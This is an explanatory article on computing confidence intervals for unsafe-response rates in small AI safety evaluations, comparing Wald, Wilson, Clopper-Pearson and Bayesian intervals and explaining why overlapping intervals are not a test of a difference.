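# Confidence intervals for unsafe rates in small AI safety evaluations, and when separated intervals show a real reduction

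## What does an unsafe rate from a few hundred prompts estimate?

A safety evaluation measures how often a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, gives harmful answers. Testers send the model a set of harmful or risky prompts, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons, and report the unsafe rate, which is the share of its answers that are unsafe. Red teamers, who attack models on purpose to find their weak points, call this the "attack success rate". Companies more often publish the share of safe answers.

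Developers and researchers use unsafe rates to claim that a safety change or a newer model has made harmful answers rarer. The test sets are often small. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a defence for multi-turn conversations, uses five sets of 500 to 1,400 dialogues. *Membrane* (2026), a defence for AI agents, uses 320 harmful prompts from one public collection and 176 from another, and reports a margin of error of up to ±5.4 percentage points for the 320. Two systems can therefore differ by a few points by chance.

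### From prompts to a percentage

An unsafe rate measures a model only on the kind of prompt the testers chose, so the same model can score well on one set and badly on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its safety report for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes a single-turn test whose prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Other developers choose prompts because they are hard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set built around cases that earlier models handled poorly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

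Next, the model answers each prompt. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. The random seed is the number that starts the random number generator, so a different seed usually gives a different answer to the same prompt.

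This randomness can change a response's safety label. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four small open-weight models on 876 harmful prompts, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. At temperature 1.0, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts, depending on the model, received different labels across the five seeds. Even under greedy decoding, 4.9% to 12.0% did, which Larsen attributes to rounding in GPU arithmetic and to inconsistent labelling.

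A judge, which may be a person, a text-matching rule, a classifier or another language model, then labels each answer. The unsafe rate depends heavily on the definition the judge applies. In Larsen's closer study of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the judge sorted answers into refusals (83.1%), partial answers with caveats (10.9%) and full compliance (5.9%). The unsafe rate is 5.9% if only full compliance counts and 16.8% if partial answers also count. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly, and many of the answers it flagged discouraged drug use but still contained procedural detail. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from the ideal criterion it stands in for, since evaluators want to know about real harm but observe only the judge's verdicts. Judges' mistakes can distort a comparison, but the calculations below assume the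 labels are correct.

The last step is to divide the number of unsafe answers by the total number of answers. Suppose a developer sends 300 harmful prompts to a model, collects one answer to each, and the judge labels 36 of the answers unsafe. The unsafe rate is 36/300, or 12%.

### These 300 prompts, or prompts like them

The 12% describes what happened, and statistics are needed only when someone uses it to estimate one of two rates that nobody has observed. The first is the rate on these exact prompts, which is the share of unsafe answers the model would give if the developer put the same 300 prompts to it again and again. The second is the rate on the wider population of prompts that the 300 represent, which includes all the similar requests the developer could equally have used. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 release from the US standards institute, calls the corresponding quantities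 for question-answering tests "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy".

The unsafe rate for the exact 300 prompts is uncertain only because the model's answers can vary, while the rate for the wider population also depends on which prompts were sampled. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise, and uses a small example to show that data noise remains even when the answers involve no randomness. Model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. B certainly did better on these questions, but scores on different sets of 100 questions from the same source would have a standard deviation of about 5 questions, so a lead of 2 is no evidence that B is the better model.

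The right quantity to estimate depends on the claim. Only the fixed list matters in Wang's example of a driving test with published questions. A safety counterpart would be a list of known jailbreaks, prompts that once got past a model's refusals, when the developer wants to know whether those particular prompts are still blocked. Most claims that "the new model is safer" also concern prompts that nobody has tried. The choice of quantity can change the conclusion, since NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

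A little algebra shows how the two kinds of luck combine. Let x be the probability that a given prompt gets an unsafe answer from this model at these settings, and let p be the average of x over the population. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test questions as random draws from an unseen "super-population" and splits the variance of one result into two parts. Between-prompt variance is the variance of x itself, since some prompts are more dangerous than others. Within-prompt variance is the average of x(1 − x), which comes from the random draw of the answer. With one answer per prompt, scored 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe, the sum is

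(E[x²] − p²) + (p − E[x²]) = p(1 − p)

where E[x²] is the average of x². The total depends on p alone.

Two extreme cases could produce 36 unsafe answers from 300 prompts. In the first, 36 prompts always get an unsafe answer and the other 264 never do, so rerunning the test would give 12% every time and all the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. In the second, every prompt has a 12% chance of an unsafe answer, and all the uncertainty comes from the draw of the answers. Telling these cases apart takes several answers per prompt, because a single pass looks the same in both. The usual error calculation uses the total variance, p(1 − p), which includes both sources of uncertainty. It therefore suits the wider population of prompts and generally overstates the uncertainty about the exact 300. NIST reports this pattern in its own data, where the simple method gave valid intervals for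 generalized accuracy (the wider population) but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy (the exact prompts).

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0, even though this removes most of the randomness in the answers. In Miller's true-or-false example, if the values of x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the between-prompt variance is 1/12. Greedy decoding changes every probability above one half to 1 and every one below it to 0, which raises the between-prompt variance to 1/4. Temperature 0 also changes the behaviour being tested, so the result describes the model at a setting its users may never encounter.

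How far the "wider population" extends is a matter of judgement. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, point out that random sampling is easy to assume but hard to achieve or check. No one has a list of all harmful requests from which to draw 300 at random. Testers write prompts, collect them from past attacks and discard the easy ones, so the unsafe rate generalises at best to prompts that the same process would produce, which for a set like OpenAI's are hard cases.

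### The binomial model and the standard error

The standard calculation assumes that n prompts are drawn independently and that each gets one answer, which is unsafe with probability p. The number of unsafe answers then follows the binomial distribution, with mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). For 300 prompts and a true rate of 12%, the mean is 36 and the standard deviation is 5.6. If the developer repeated the evaluation many times with new prompts, the count would be between 30 and 42 about three-quarters of the time.

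Dividing by n gives the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

Evaluators don't know the true unsafe rate p, so they use the observed rate to estimate the standard error. For 36 unsafe results out of 300, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/300), or 1.9 percentage points. Halving it takes four times as many prompts because n is under the square root. The standard error also depends on the rate, and would be 2.9 points if 50% of the 300 results were unsafe.

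Both assumptions can fail. Prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together, so 300 of them carry less information than 300 unrelated prompts. Ten answers to each of 30 prompts also can't be counted as 300 prompts. *Membrane* keeps its three runs with different seeds separate because each run decides the same items again, so the results are not independent draws.

### What a 95% confidence interval means

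A confidence interval is a range around the observed rate, and the simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. A 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repetitions of the whole evaluation. Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who introduced the idea in the 1930s, stressed that the 95% describes the method over many uses; any single interval either contains the true rate or doesn't.

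Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. The stated coverage is 95%, but the actual coverage may be lower because the formula is a poor approximation or because its assumptions are false.

Saying that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying in the computed interval requires a prior distribution, which describes which rates were plausible before the test, as Greenland and colleagues explain. People very often make this claim without one. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, many of them researchers. In one of the studies, Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% of them rejected all six. If two independent evaluations of the same model are equally precise,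 the second rate has about an 83% chance of falling inside the first interval, not the 95% that people commonly expect.

Greenland and colleagues also give a safer reading, in which the interval is the range of values for the true rate that are reasonably compatible with the data, provided the assumptions hold.

### From 36 unsafe answers to 18

The developer then changes the model's safety training and runs the evaluation again with 300 prompts. This time the judge labels 18 answers unsafe, a rate of 6% with a standard error of 1.4 points.

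The fall from 12% to 6% is an absolute reduction of 6 percentage points, or six fewer unsafe answers per hundred prompts, and a relative reduction of one half. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*, a paper on teaching these measures in medicine, points out that a fall from 10% to 5% and a fall from 2% to 1% are both relative reductions of 50%, and that both laypeople and health professionals find the relative figure more convincing. Model reports have the same ambiguity. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67% of Anthropic's harmful requests and the earlier Claude Opus 5 to 96.34%. These rates differ by less than two percentage points, but the corresponding unsafe rates are 5.33% and 3.66%, so the newer model gave about 46% more unsafe answers.

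The developer can't tell from either figure whether the change had an effect. The null hypothesis is that the true unsafe rate is the same before and after the change, and that the gap between 36 and 18 is due to chance. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption of the calculation were true. A small p-value means the data would be surprising under those assumptions. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and Greenland and colleagues add that it can be small because a different assumption failed, for instance because someone ran many comparisons and reported the most striking one.

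By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less. That threshold sets the false-alarm rate, which is the share of ineffective changes that would still produce a significant result. A developer who tried 20 ineffective safety changes would expect about one significant result, and half the time it would show an increase in unsafe answers.

Power is the probability that the test detects a real reduction of a given size. It grows with the number of prompts, and an evaluation with low power will often miss a real reduction. A common design goal is 80% power. If two teams independently test the same real reduction with that power, both find a significant result 64% of the time. In another 32% of cases only one team does, so their results seem to contradict each other.

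The developer got 36 unsafe answers from 300 prompts before the change and 18 from 300 after it. They have to decide whether this drop is larger than chance would produce between two runs of that size.

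## How is a 95% interval computed, and which formula works when unsafe answers are rare?

Before comparing 36 unsafe answers with 18, the developer needs a margin of error for each count. The Wald interval is simply the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Almost all textbooks teach it, although statisticians have known for decades that it fails when events are rare. It differs from better formulas by about half a percentage point for 18 or 36 unsafe answers out of 300, but it can be badly wrong when there is only one unsafe answer or none.

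The formulas below assume independent prompts with one answer each. In them, x is the number of unsafe answers, n is the number of prompts, p̂ = x/n is the observed unsafe rate and p is the unknown true rate. The formulas use z = 1.96 (z² ≈ 3.84) because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

### The Wald interval

The Wald interval is

p̂ ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 18 unsafe answers the interval runs from 3.3% to 8.7%, and for 36 it runs from 8.3% to 15.7%. The calculation relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve more closely as the number of results grows.

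The formula's weak point is that it computes the standard error from the observed rate instead of the true one. Suppose the true rate is 6%, but chance produces only 11 unsafe answers instead of the expected 18. The observed rate is then 3.7%, and the standard error computed from it is 1.1 percentage points instead of 1.4. The resulting interval, 1.5% to 5.8%, misses the true rate. An unusually high count makes the interval wider than it should be. As a result, when a Wald interval for a rare event misses the true rate, it usually lies below it and makes the model look safer than it is.

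### The Wilson interval

Edwin Wilson, an American statistician, published a better method in 1927. It tests every possible true rate, using the standard error that belongs to that rate. A rate p stays in the interval if the observed rate is within 1.96 of those standard errors:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z√(p(1 − p)/n)

The Wilson interval is asymmetric because observed rates scatter more when the true rate is higher (up to 50%). A low observed rate is therefore easier to reconcile with a true rate some way above it than with one equally far below. In the earlier example, 18 unsafe answers gave an observed rate of 6%. If the true rate were 9%, the standard error would be 1.65 points and observed rates down to 5.8% would be unsurprising, so the interval includes 9%. If the true rate were 3.5%, the standard error would be only 1.06 points and observed rates above 5.6% would be surprising, so the interval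 excludes 3.5%, although it is closer to 6% than 9% is.

Nobody has to test the rates one by one. Squaring both sides of the condition gives a quadratic inequality in p,

(n + z²)p² − (2x + z²)p + x²/n ≤ 0

and its two roots are the ends of the interval:

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± [z/(n + z²)] × √(x(n − x)/n + z²/4)

For 18 unsafe answers out of 300, the Wilson interval has a midpoint of 19.92/303.84, or 6.6%, and a half-width of 2.7 points. It runs from 3.8% to 9.3%, which is 2.2 points below the observed rate of 6% and 3.3 points above it. For 36 out of 300, the interval is 8.8% to 16.2%. In the unlucky case with 11 unsafe answers, the interval is 2.1% to 6.4%, which does contain the true rate of 6%.

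The midpoint is a weighted average of the observed rate and one half, as Agresti and Coull (1998) point out in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*. The weight on the observed rate is n/(n + z²), which is 98.7% with 300 prompts, so the midpoint is only slightly closer to one half than the observed rate is.

Agresti and Coull simplified Wilson's interval for teaching. Their method adds z²/2, or about two, to both the number of unsafe answers and the number of safe ones, then applies the Wald formula to the new counts. The resulting interval has the same midpoint as Wilson's and is never narrower. For 18 and 36 unsafe answers, the two intervals agree to the first decimal place.

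### Exact and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval still relies on a bell curve. Clopper and Pearson avoided this in 1934 by working directly with binomial probabilities. For 18 unsafe answers, their lower limit is 3.6%, the true rate at which 18 or more would occur 2.5% of the time. Their upper limit is 9.3%, the true rate at which 18 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which statisticians call "exact", has at least a 95% probability of containing the true unsafe rate, and often well above 95%. The probability can't be exactly 95% for every true rate because counts of unsafe answers are whole numbers, which makes it change in jumps.

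A Bayesian interval starts from a prior distribution over the true rate and updates it with the data. The convenient choice is a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the updated distribution (the posterior) is Beta(a + x, b + n − x), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. Two priors are common:

- The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats all rates as equally plausible. The posterior for 18 out of 300 is Beta(19, 283).
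- The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0 and 1. The posterior is Beta(18.5, 282.5).

Given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in such an interval. The Clopper–Pearson limits are also Beta percentiles, the lower from Beta(x, n − x + 1) and the upper from Beta(x + 1, n − x). The Jeffreys interval always lies inside the Clopper–Pearson interval.

| Method | 36 of 300 | 18 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
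|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 8.3–15.7% | 3.3–8.7% | 0–0% |
| Wilson | 8.8–16.2% | 3.8–9.3% | 0–1.3% |
| Agresti–Coull | 8.8–16.2% | 3.8–9.3% | 0–1.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 8.5–16.2% | 3.6–9.3% | 0–1.2% |
| Beta, uniform prior | 8.8–16.2% | 3.8–9.3% | 0–1.2% |
| Beta, Jeffreys prior | 8.7–16.0% | 3.7–9.1% | 0–0.8% |

For each of the developer's two counts, every method except Wald gives nearly the same interval. The intervals for 36 and 18 overlap slightly in every row, but we cannot determine from this overlap whether the fall is real.

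### Why the bootstrap does not help

Many evaluation tools use the bootstrap, which estimates the interval by resampling the data instead of using a formula. The program draws 300 labels at random from the 300 observed ones, with replacement, so some labels can appear several times and others not at all. It records the unsafe rate in the new sample, repeats the process thousands of times and uses the range of the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

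When answers are labeled only safe or unsafe, the bootstrap repeats the Wald interval's mistake. The number of unsafe answers in each new sample follows a binomial distribution whose true rate is set to the observed rate. If the observed rate is 6%, the bootstrap therefore reproduces the spread at 6% and misses the larger spread that would occur if the true rate were 9%. For 18 unsafe answers, the bootstrap interval is 3.3% to 8.7%, the same as Wald's. For one unsafe answer, it is 0% to 1.0%, while the Wilson interval is 0.06% to 1.9%. If no answer is unsafe, no new sample contains an unsafe answer either, so the bootstrap interval has zero width.

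Drawing more bootstrap resamples doesn't help, because they can't contain kinds of answer that the original sample lacks. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested many interval methods on simulated AI evaluations of 15 to 100 items. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all settings, and Arawjo strongly advises against them below 100 items. For a single rate based on yes-or-no labels, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval.

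### How often each interval contains the true rate

Coverage can be calculated without simulation. For a given true rate and number of prompts, one works out the interval for every possible count, notes which intervals contain the true rate and adds up the binomial probabilities of those counts. With 300 prompts the results are:

| True unsafe rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
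| 12% | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| 6% | 94% | 96% | 96% |
| 1% | 80% | 97% | 99% |

If the true unsafe rate is 1%, a 300-prompt test produces zero or one unsafe answers about 20% of the time. In both cases the Wald interval ends below 1%, which makes the model look safer than it is. Almost all of the interval's misses are underestimates like these, and a 95% interval should miss only about 5% of the time.

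Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that the Wald interval's coverage is also erratic. With 100 trials, coverage is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% but 91.1% at 10.7%. Larger samples don't reliably improve coverage. At a true rate of 0.5%, it rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592.

A single count causes that drop. When one event is observed, the upper end of the Wald interval is just above the true rate of 0.5% with 591 trials and just below it with 592. The chance of seeing exactly one event is about 15%, so coverage falls by about 15 percentage points. Every method has some jumps like this because counts are whole numbers, but the Wilson interval's are smaller over most of the range.

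Textbooks usually recommend the Wald interval only under certain conditions, such as at least 5 or 10 expected events. Brown and colleagues found that such rules give little protection. For large samples with at least 10 expected events, the Wald interval's coverage can still fall to 90.5%, compared with 93.8% for Wilson. They recommend the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for 40 trials or fewer. Above 40, they find Wilson, Jeffreys and Agresti–Coull comparable and prefer Agresti–Coull for its simplicity.

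### Can evaluators of language models use the normal approximation?

Miller recommends the Wald interval for language model evaluations. It relies on the central limit theorem, which applies to any score with finite variance, so the same method works for yes-or-no labels and fractional scores when there are many questions. The method also extends easily to related groups of questions and to comparisons between models. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. Miller also suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation about detecting differences between models.

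Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against using intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations. They computed several kinds of interval for every dataset and counted how often each kind contained the true rate.

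With 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the normal approximation (the Wald interval) contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%, while Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to it even in the smallest datasets. Agresti and Coull had earlier averaged over the same even spread of true rates and found similar coverage at a sample size of 100, with 92.2% for Wald and 95.1% for Wilson.

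An even spread of true rates favors the Wald interval because most of the rates lie far from 0 and 1, where it works best. Unsafe rates are usually low, so the average shortfall in safety evaluations is probably larger than 2.5 points. Bowyer and colleagues found much the same pattern with the true success rate fixed at 50%, 80% or 95%. When they drew the true rates from a narrow range, Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior were too wide in small datasets, but this problem shrank quickly as the datasets grew.

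Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single rate. They deliberately do not give a sample size above which the normal approximation is safe, and argue that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse in large samples. SciPy, a free Python library, computes the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals.

The two recommendations conflict less than the titles suggest. Miller's illustrative figures include a coding test with 164 questions and a score of 83.6%, or about 27 wrong answers, which is enough for the Wald and Wilson intervals to be similar. The Wald interval's accuracy depends more on the number of unsafe answers than on the number of prompts. If the true unsafe rate is 1%, Miller's 1,000 questions produce about 10 unsafe answers on average, and the Wald interval's coverage is about 93%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the same 1,000 questions produce no unsafe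 answers 37% of the time. In those cases the Wald interval runs from zero to zero and misses the true rate, so its coverage can't exceed 63%.

An evaluator with several dozen unsafe answers, and at least as many safe ones, can use either method. With fewer than about 20 unsafe answers, the Wilson interval is clearly better at any sample size, and it takes no extra work.

*PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, had people rate 360 safety cases and found 13 failures, or 3.6%. The published Clopper–Pearson interval is 1.9% to 6.1%. The Wilson interval is 2.1% to 6.1%, and the Wald interval is 1.7% to 5.5%. In one subgroup, 1 of 72 cases failed. The Wald interval for that subgroup is −1.3% to 4.1%, which includes impossible negative rates, while the Wilson interval is 0.2% to 7.5%.

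### When no answer is unsafe

Suppose the developer's next model gives no unsafe answers to the 300 prompts. The observed rate is 0%, so the estimated standard error √(0 × 1/300) is also zero. The Wald interval is then 0% to 0%, as if the test had proved that the model never gives an unsafe answer.

Medical researchers met this problem when small drug trials recorded no serious side effects. Hanley and Lippman-Hand wrote the classic paper on it in 1983. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts their warning that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero.

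The useful question is how high the true rate could be and still plausibly produce no unsafe answers. If the true rate is p, the probability that n independent answers are all safe is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit:

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 prompts this is 0.99%. At any higher true rate, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time.

The "rule of three" is a shortcut for the same limit. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of (1 − p)ⁿ is close to −np, so the limit is about 3/n. With 300 prompts that is 1%. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators now call for it when a trial has recorded no cases of a given side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above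 30. The 3 depends on the confidence level, so a 99% limit uses 4.6/n instead, which is 1.5% for 300 prompts.

This limit is one-sided: it states only how high the rate might be, and the whole 5% chance of error is on that side. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% for each side, so its exact upper limit is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

or about 3.7/n. For 300 prompts that is 1.2%. The Wilson formula with x = 0 becomes much simpler, and its upper limit is

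z²/(n + z²)

which is 3.84/303.84, or 1.3%. All three limits are legitimate, but a report has to state which one it uses, since the one-sided limit looks about a fifth lower than the two-sided ones from the same data.

A one-sided limit suits a claim such as "the unsafe rate is below 1%", but evaluators should choose it before they see the results. If they normally report two-sided intervals and switch to one-sided limits only when they find no unsafe answers, the chance that the interval misses the true rate can rise to 7.5% (5% on one side plus 2.5% on the other).

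For 0 unsafe answers out of 300, the Jeffreys interval has an upper limit of 0.8%, but a model with a true unsafe rate of 0.9% would still give no unsafe answers in 300 about 7% of the time. Brown and colleagues consider the Jeffreys limit too low and suggest replacing it with the exact two-sided one. The Agresti–Coull upper limit is too high, at 1.5%, and its lower limit is below zero and has to be cut off.

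No formula corrects for a judge that misses unsafe answers. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial with no recorded side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a judge catches only half of the unsafe answers, a calculated upper limit of 1% should really be about 2%.

### How many clean answers put the rate below 0.1%?

An upper limit of 1% may be too high. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day, so even very rare unsafe behaviour will occur. If one request in a thousand resembled the test prompts, a billion requests would include a million such requests, and a 1% unsafe rate would mean 10,000 unsafe answers.

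The formulas for zero unsafe answers can be turned round to give the number of prompts a developer needs, provided every answer is safe:

| Upper limit on the unsafe rate | One-sided exact | Two-sided exact | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 368 | 381 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 | 3,838 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 36,887 | 38,411 |

Lowering the upper limit tenfold takes ten times as many prompts. The 300-prompt test has one more answer than it needs to support a claim of "below 1%", but a claim of "below 0.1%" would need a test ten times as large.

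The prompt counts in the table are also minimums. A model whose true rate is 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of answering 2,995 prompts without an unsafe answer. If one answer is unsafe, the developer needs about 4,740 prompts to establish the same one-sided limit. The developer must also fix the number of prompts in advance, because adding prompts until the limit looks good enough changes the error rate.

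Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses, an elevated unsafe rate and a rate half as high, and calculates how much more probable a clean result (no unsafe answers) is under the lower one. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as probable at a rate of 0.5% as at 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely distinguishes between those two rates.

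Kaur concludes that safety benchmarks of ordinary size can support claims about common kinds of harm but not about rare, catastrophic ones. Measuring a very rare harm would take more prompts than developers could realistically run, so they need a different kind of evidence. One option is to use skilled attackers who would nearly always break an unsafe model but rarely a safe one, because a single failed attempt by them is far more informative than a fixed list of prompts. A stricter judge that counts borderline answers as unsafe can also help by making the event more common and easier to measure, although the rate then describes a milder harm.

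*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* presents another method, which steers a model towards harmful outputs and uses established rare-event techniques to estimate small probabilities from fewer samples. These estimates depend on assumptions that a simple count of clean answers does not need.

### Guaranteed coverage or narrower intervals?

Of the intervals compared, only Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage at every true rate. Statisticians disagree about whether that guarantee is worth the extra width.

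Agresti and Coull argue that Clopper–Pearson is usually too cautious, because most people who use a 95% interval expect it to be right about 95% of the time across many applications and do not think about the worst possible true rate. Averaged over all true rates, Clopper–Pearson's coverage is 98.0% with 15 trials and 96.5% with 100, while Wilson's is 95.3% and 95.1%. With 100 trials, for 96% of the possible true rates, Wilson's coverage is closer to 95% than Clopper–Pearson's. Brown and colleagues also call Clopper–Pearson "wastefully conservative".

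Several statisticians objected in replies published with the article by Brown and colleagues. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is a smaller fault than too little. They also pointed out that computer-intensive methods, such as one developed by Blyth, Still and Casella, guarantee at least 95% coverage, as Clopper–Pearson does, but give narrower intervals. In their comparison with 25 trials, the Blyth–Still–Casella interval was on average even shorter than Wilson's when the true rate was below 10%.

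Brown and colleagues replied that nearly all statistical models are approximations, so a guarantee of "at least 95%" is rarely as reliable as it sounds. This applies strongly to safety evaluations, because the guarantee holds only if the prompts are independent draws from the population of interest and the judge's labels are correct, and evaluators can seldom be sure of either. Brown and colleagues also noted that the guaranteed intervals could be 8% to 10% longer than Jeffreys or Wilson intervals at some true rates.

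The best argument against the Wilson interval is its poor coverage at some very low rates. Agresti and Coull report that with 100 trials, its coverage falls to 83.8% at a true rate of 0.2%. They consider this a minor problem because coverage is below 90% for only 0.2% of possible true rates. But those rates are next to 0% and 100%, and a well-trained model's unsafe rate may be among them.

The Wilson interval's low coverage here is less worrying because its misses make the model look slightly more dangerous than it is, whereas the Wald interval's typical miss makes a model look safer. With 300 prompts, Wilson coverage is lowest at a true rate just under 0.06%. At that rate, about 16% of evaluations produce at least one unsafe answer, and the Wilson interval for one unsafe answer begins just above the true rate. Agresti and Coull suggest replacing the lower limit with 0.051/n when there is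 exactly one unsafe answer. For 300 prompts, this lowers the limit from 0.06% to 0.02%, and in large samples it raises the minimum coverage to about 89.5%.

For the developer's 18 unsafe answers, the Clopper–Pearson interval is only about 5% wider than Wilson's, despite its guarantee, and nearly all the extra width is at the lower end. Both upper limits round to 9.3%, so either formula works for estimating how high the unsafe rate could be.

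Recent AI evaluations use both Clopper–Pearson and Wilson intervals. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), which measures how often models overstep their instructions or limits, reports Clopper–Pearson intervals for single rates. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, uses Wilson because it is narrower and remains stable near 0% and 100%. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson because its task groups are small and many of its rates are near zero. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson for tests of AI agents because the Wald interval shrinks to zero width when an agent always succeeds or always fails.

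The Wilson interval is a sensible default for reporting an unsafe rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval is better when a decision depends on a guaranteed error rate, such as when a developer has committed to releasing a model only if its unsafe rate is shown to be below a fixed threshold.

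## Is checking whether two intervals overlap the same as testing the difference?

A standard test of the developer's fall from 36 to 18 unsafe answers gives a p-value of about 0.01, well below the usual threshold of 0.05. Yet the Wilson intervals for the two results overlap between 8.8% and 9.3%, and many readers would conclude from that overlap that the fall could easily be chance.

Checking for overlap is stricter than testing the difference. If two 95% intervals are separate, the difference is significant at the 5% level, provided the standard errors are right. If they overlap, the difference may still be significant.

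Researchers often treat checking for overlap as a test of the difference. According to *Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2009), *On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap* (Schenker and Gentleman, 2001) found more than 60 articles in health-science journals that had done so. An example from AI research is *XREPOTEST* (2026), which measures how well language models write software tests. It treats the top model as distinguishable from the runner-up if their intervals do not overlap. The intervals were separate in 10 of 25 settings, but the overlap in the other 15 doesn't show that the top two models tied.

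### The two thresholds

Call the observed rates p̂₁ (before) and p̂₂ (after), and their standard errors SE₁ and SE₂. With the simple symmetric interval, the lower end of the "before" interval is p̂₁ − 1.96 SE₁ and the upper end of the "after" interval is p̂₂ + 1.96 SE₂. The intervals are separate if the first number is larger than the second, which means

p̂₁ − p̂₂ > 1.96(SE₁ + SE₂)

The test uses the standard error of the difference instead. When the two samples are independent, their variances add, so this standard error is √(SE₁² + SE₂²). The difference is significant if

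p̂₁ − p̂₂ > 1.96√(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The second threshold is lower because (SE₁ + SE₂)² equals SE₁² + SE₂² plus the positive term 2SE₁SE₂. If the two standard errors are the short sides of a right triangle, the test uses the long side, which is always shorter than the other two put together.

Intuitively, if a safety change has no effect, chance can separate the intervals only by pushing the first rate up and the second rate down, by a combined distance of at least the sum of the two margins of error. Two independent errors rarely combine to produce a gap that large.

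In the running example, the standard errors are 1.88 and 1.37 percentage points. The intervals separate if the gap between the two rates is more than about 6.4 points, but a gap of about 4.6 points is enough to pass the test. The observed gap is 6.0 points, so it passes the test even though the intervals overlap. The usual two-proportion test differs very slightly from the formula above because it estimates the standard error from the combined rate of 54 out of 600. It gives z = 2.57, where z is the gap divided by its standard error.

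Miller notes that an analyst can test the difference between two models using their separately reported scores and standard errors, even if the two reports used different random subsets of the questions.

### How strict is the overlap rule?

If the two standard errors are equal, the 95% intervals just touch when the estimates are 2 × 1.96 standard errors apart. The standard error of the difference is √2 times either one, so z is 1.96 × √2, or 2.77, and the p-value is 0.0056. A reader who looks for separate 95% intervals is in effect testing the difference at about the 0.6% level instead of 5%.

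The rule becomes less strict as the standard errors become less equal. If one is K times the other, touching intervals have

z = 1.96(1 + K)/√(1 + K²)

Maghsoodloo and Huang (2010), in *Comparing the overlapping of two independent confidence intervals*, worked out the resulting false-alarm rates, which are the p-values in this table:

| Ratio of standard errors | z when the intervals touch | Two-sided p-value |
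|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2.77 | 0.006 |
| 2 to 1 | 2.63 | 0.009 |
| 5 to 1 | 2.31 | 0.021 |
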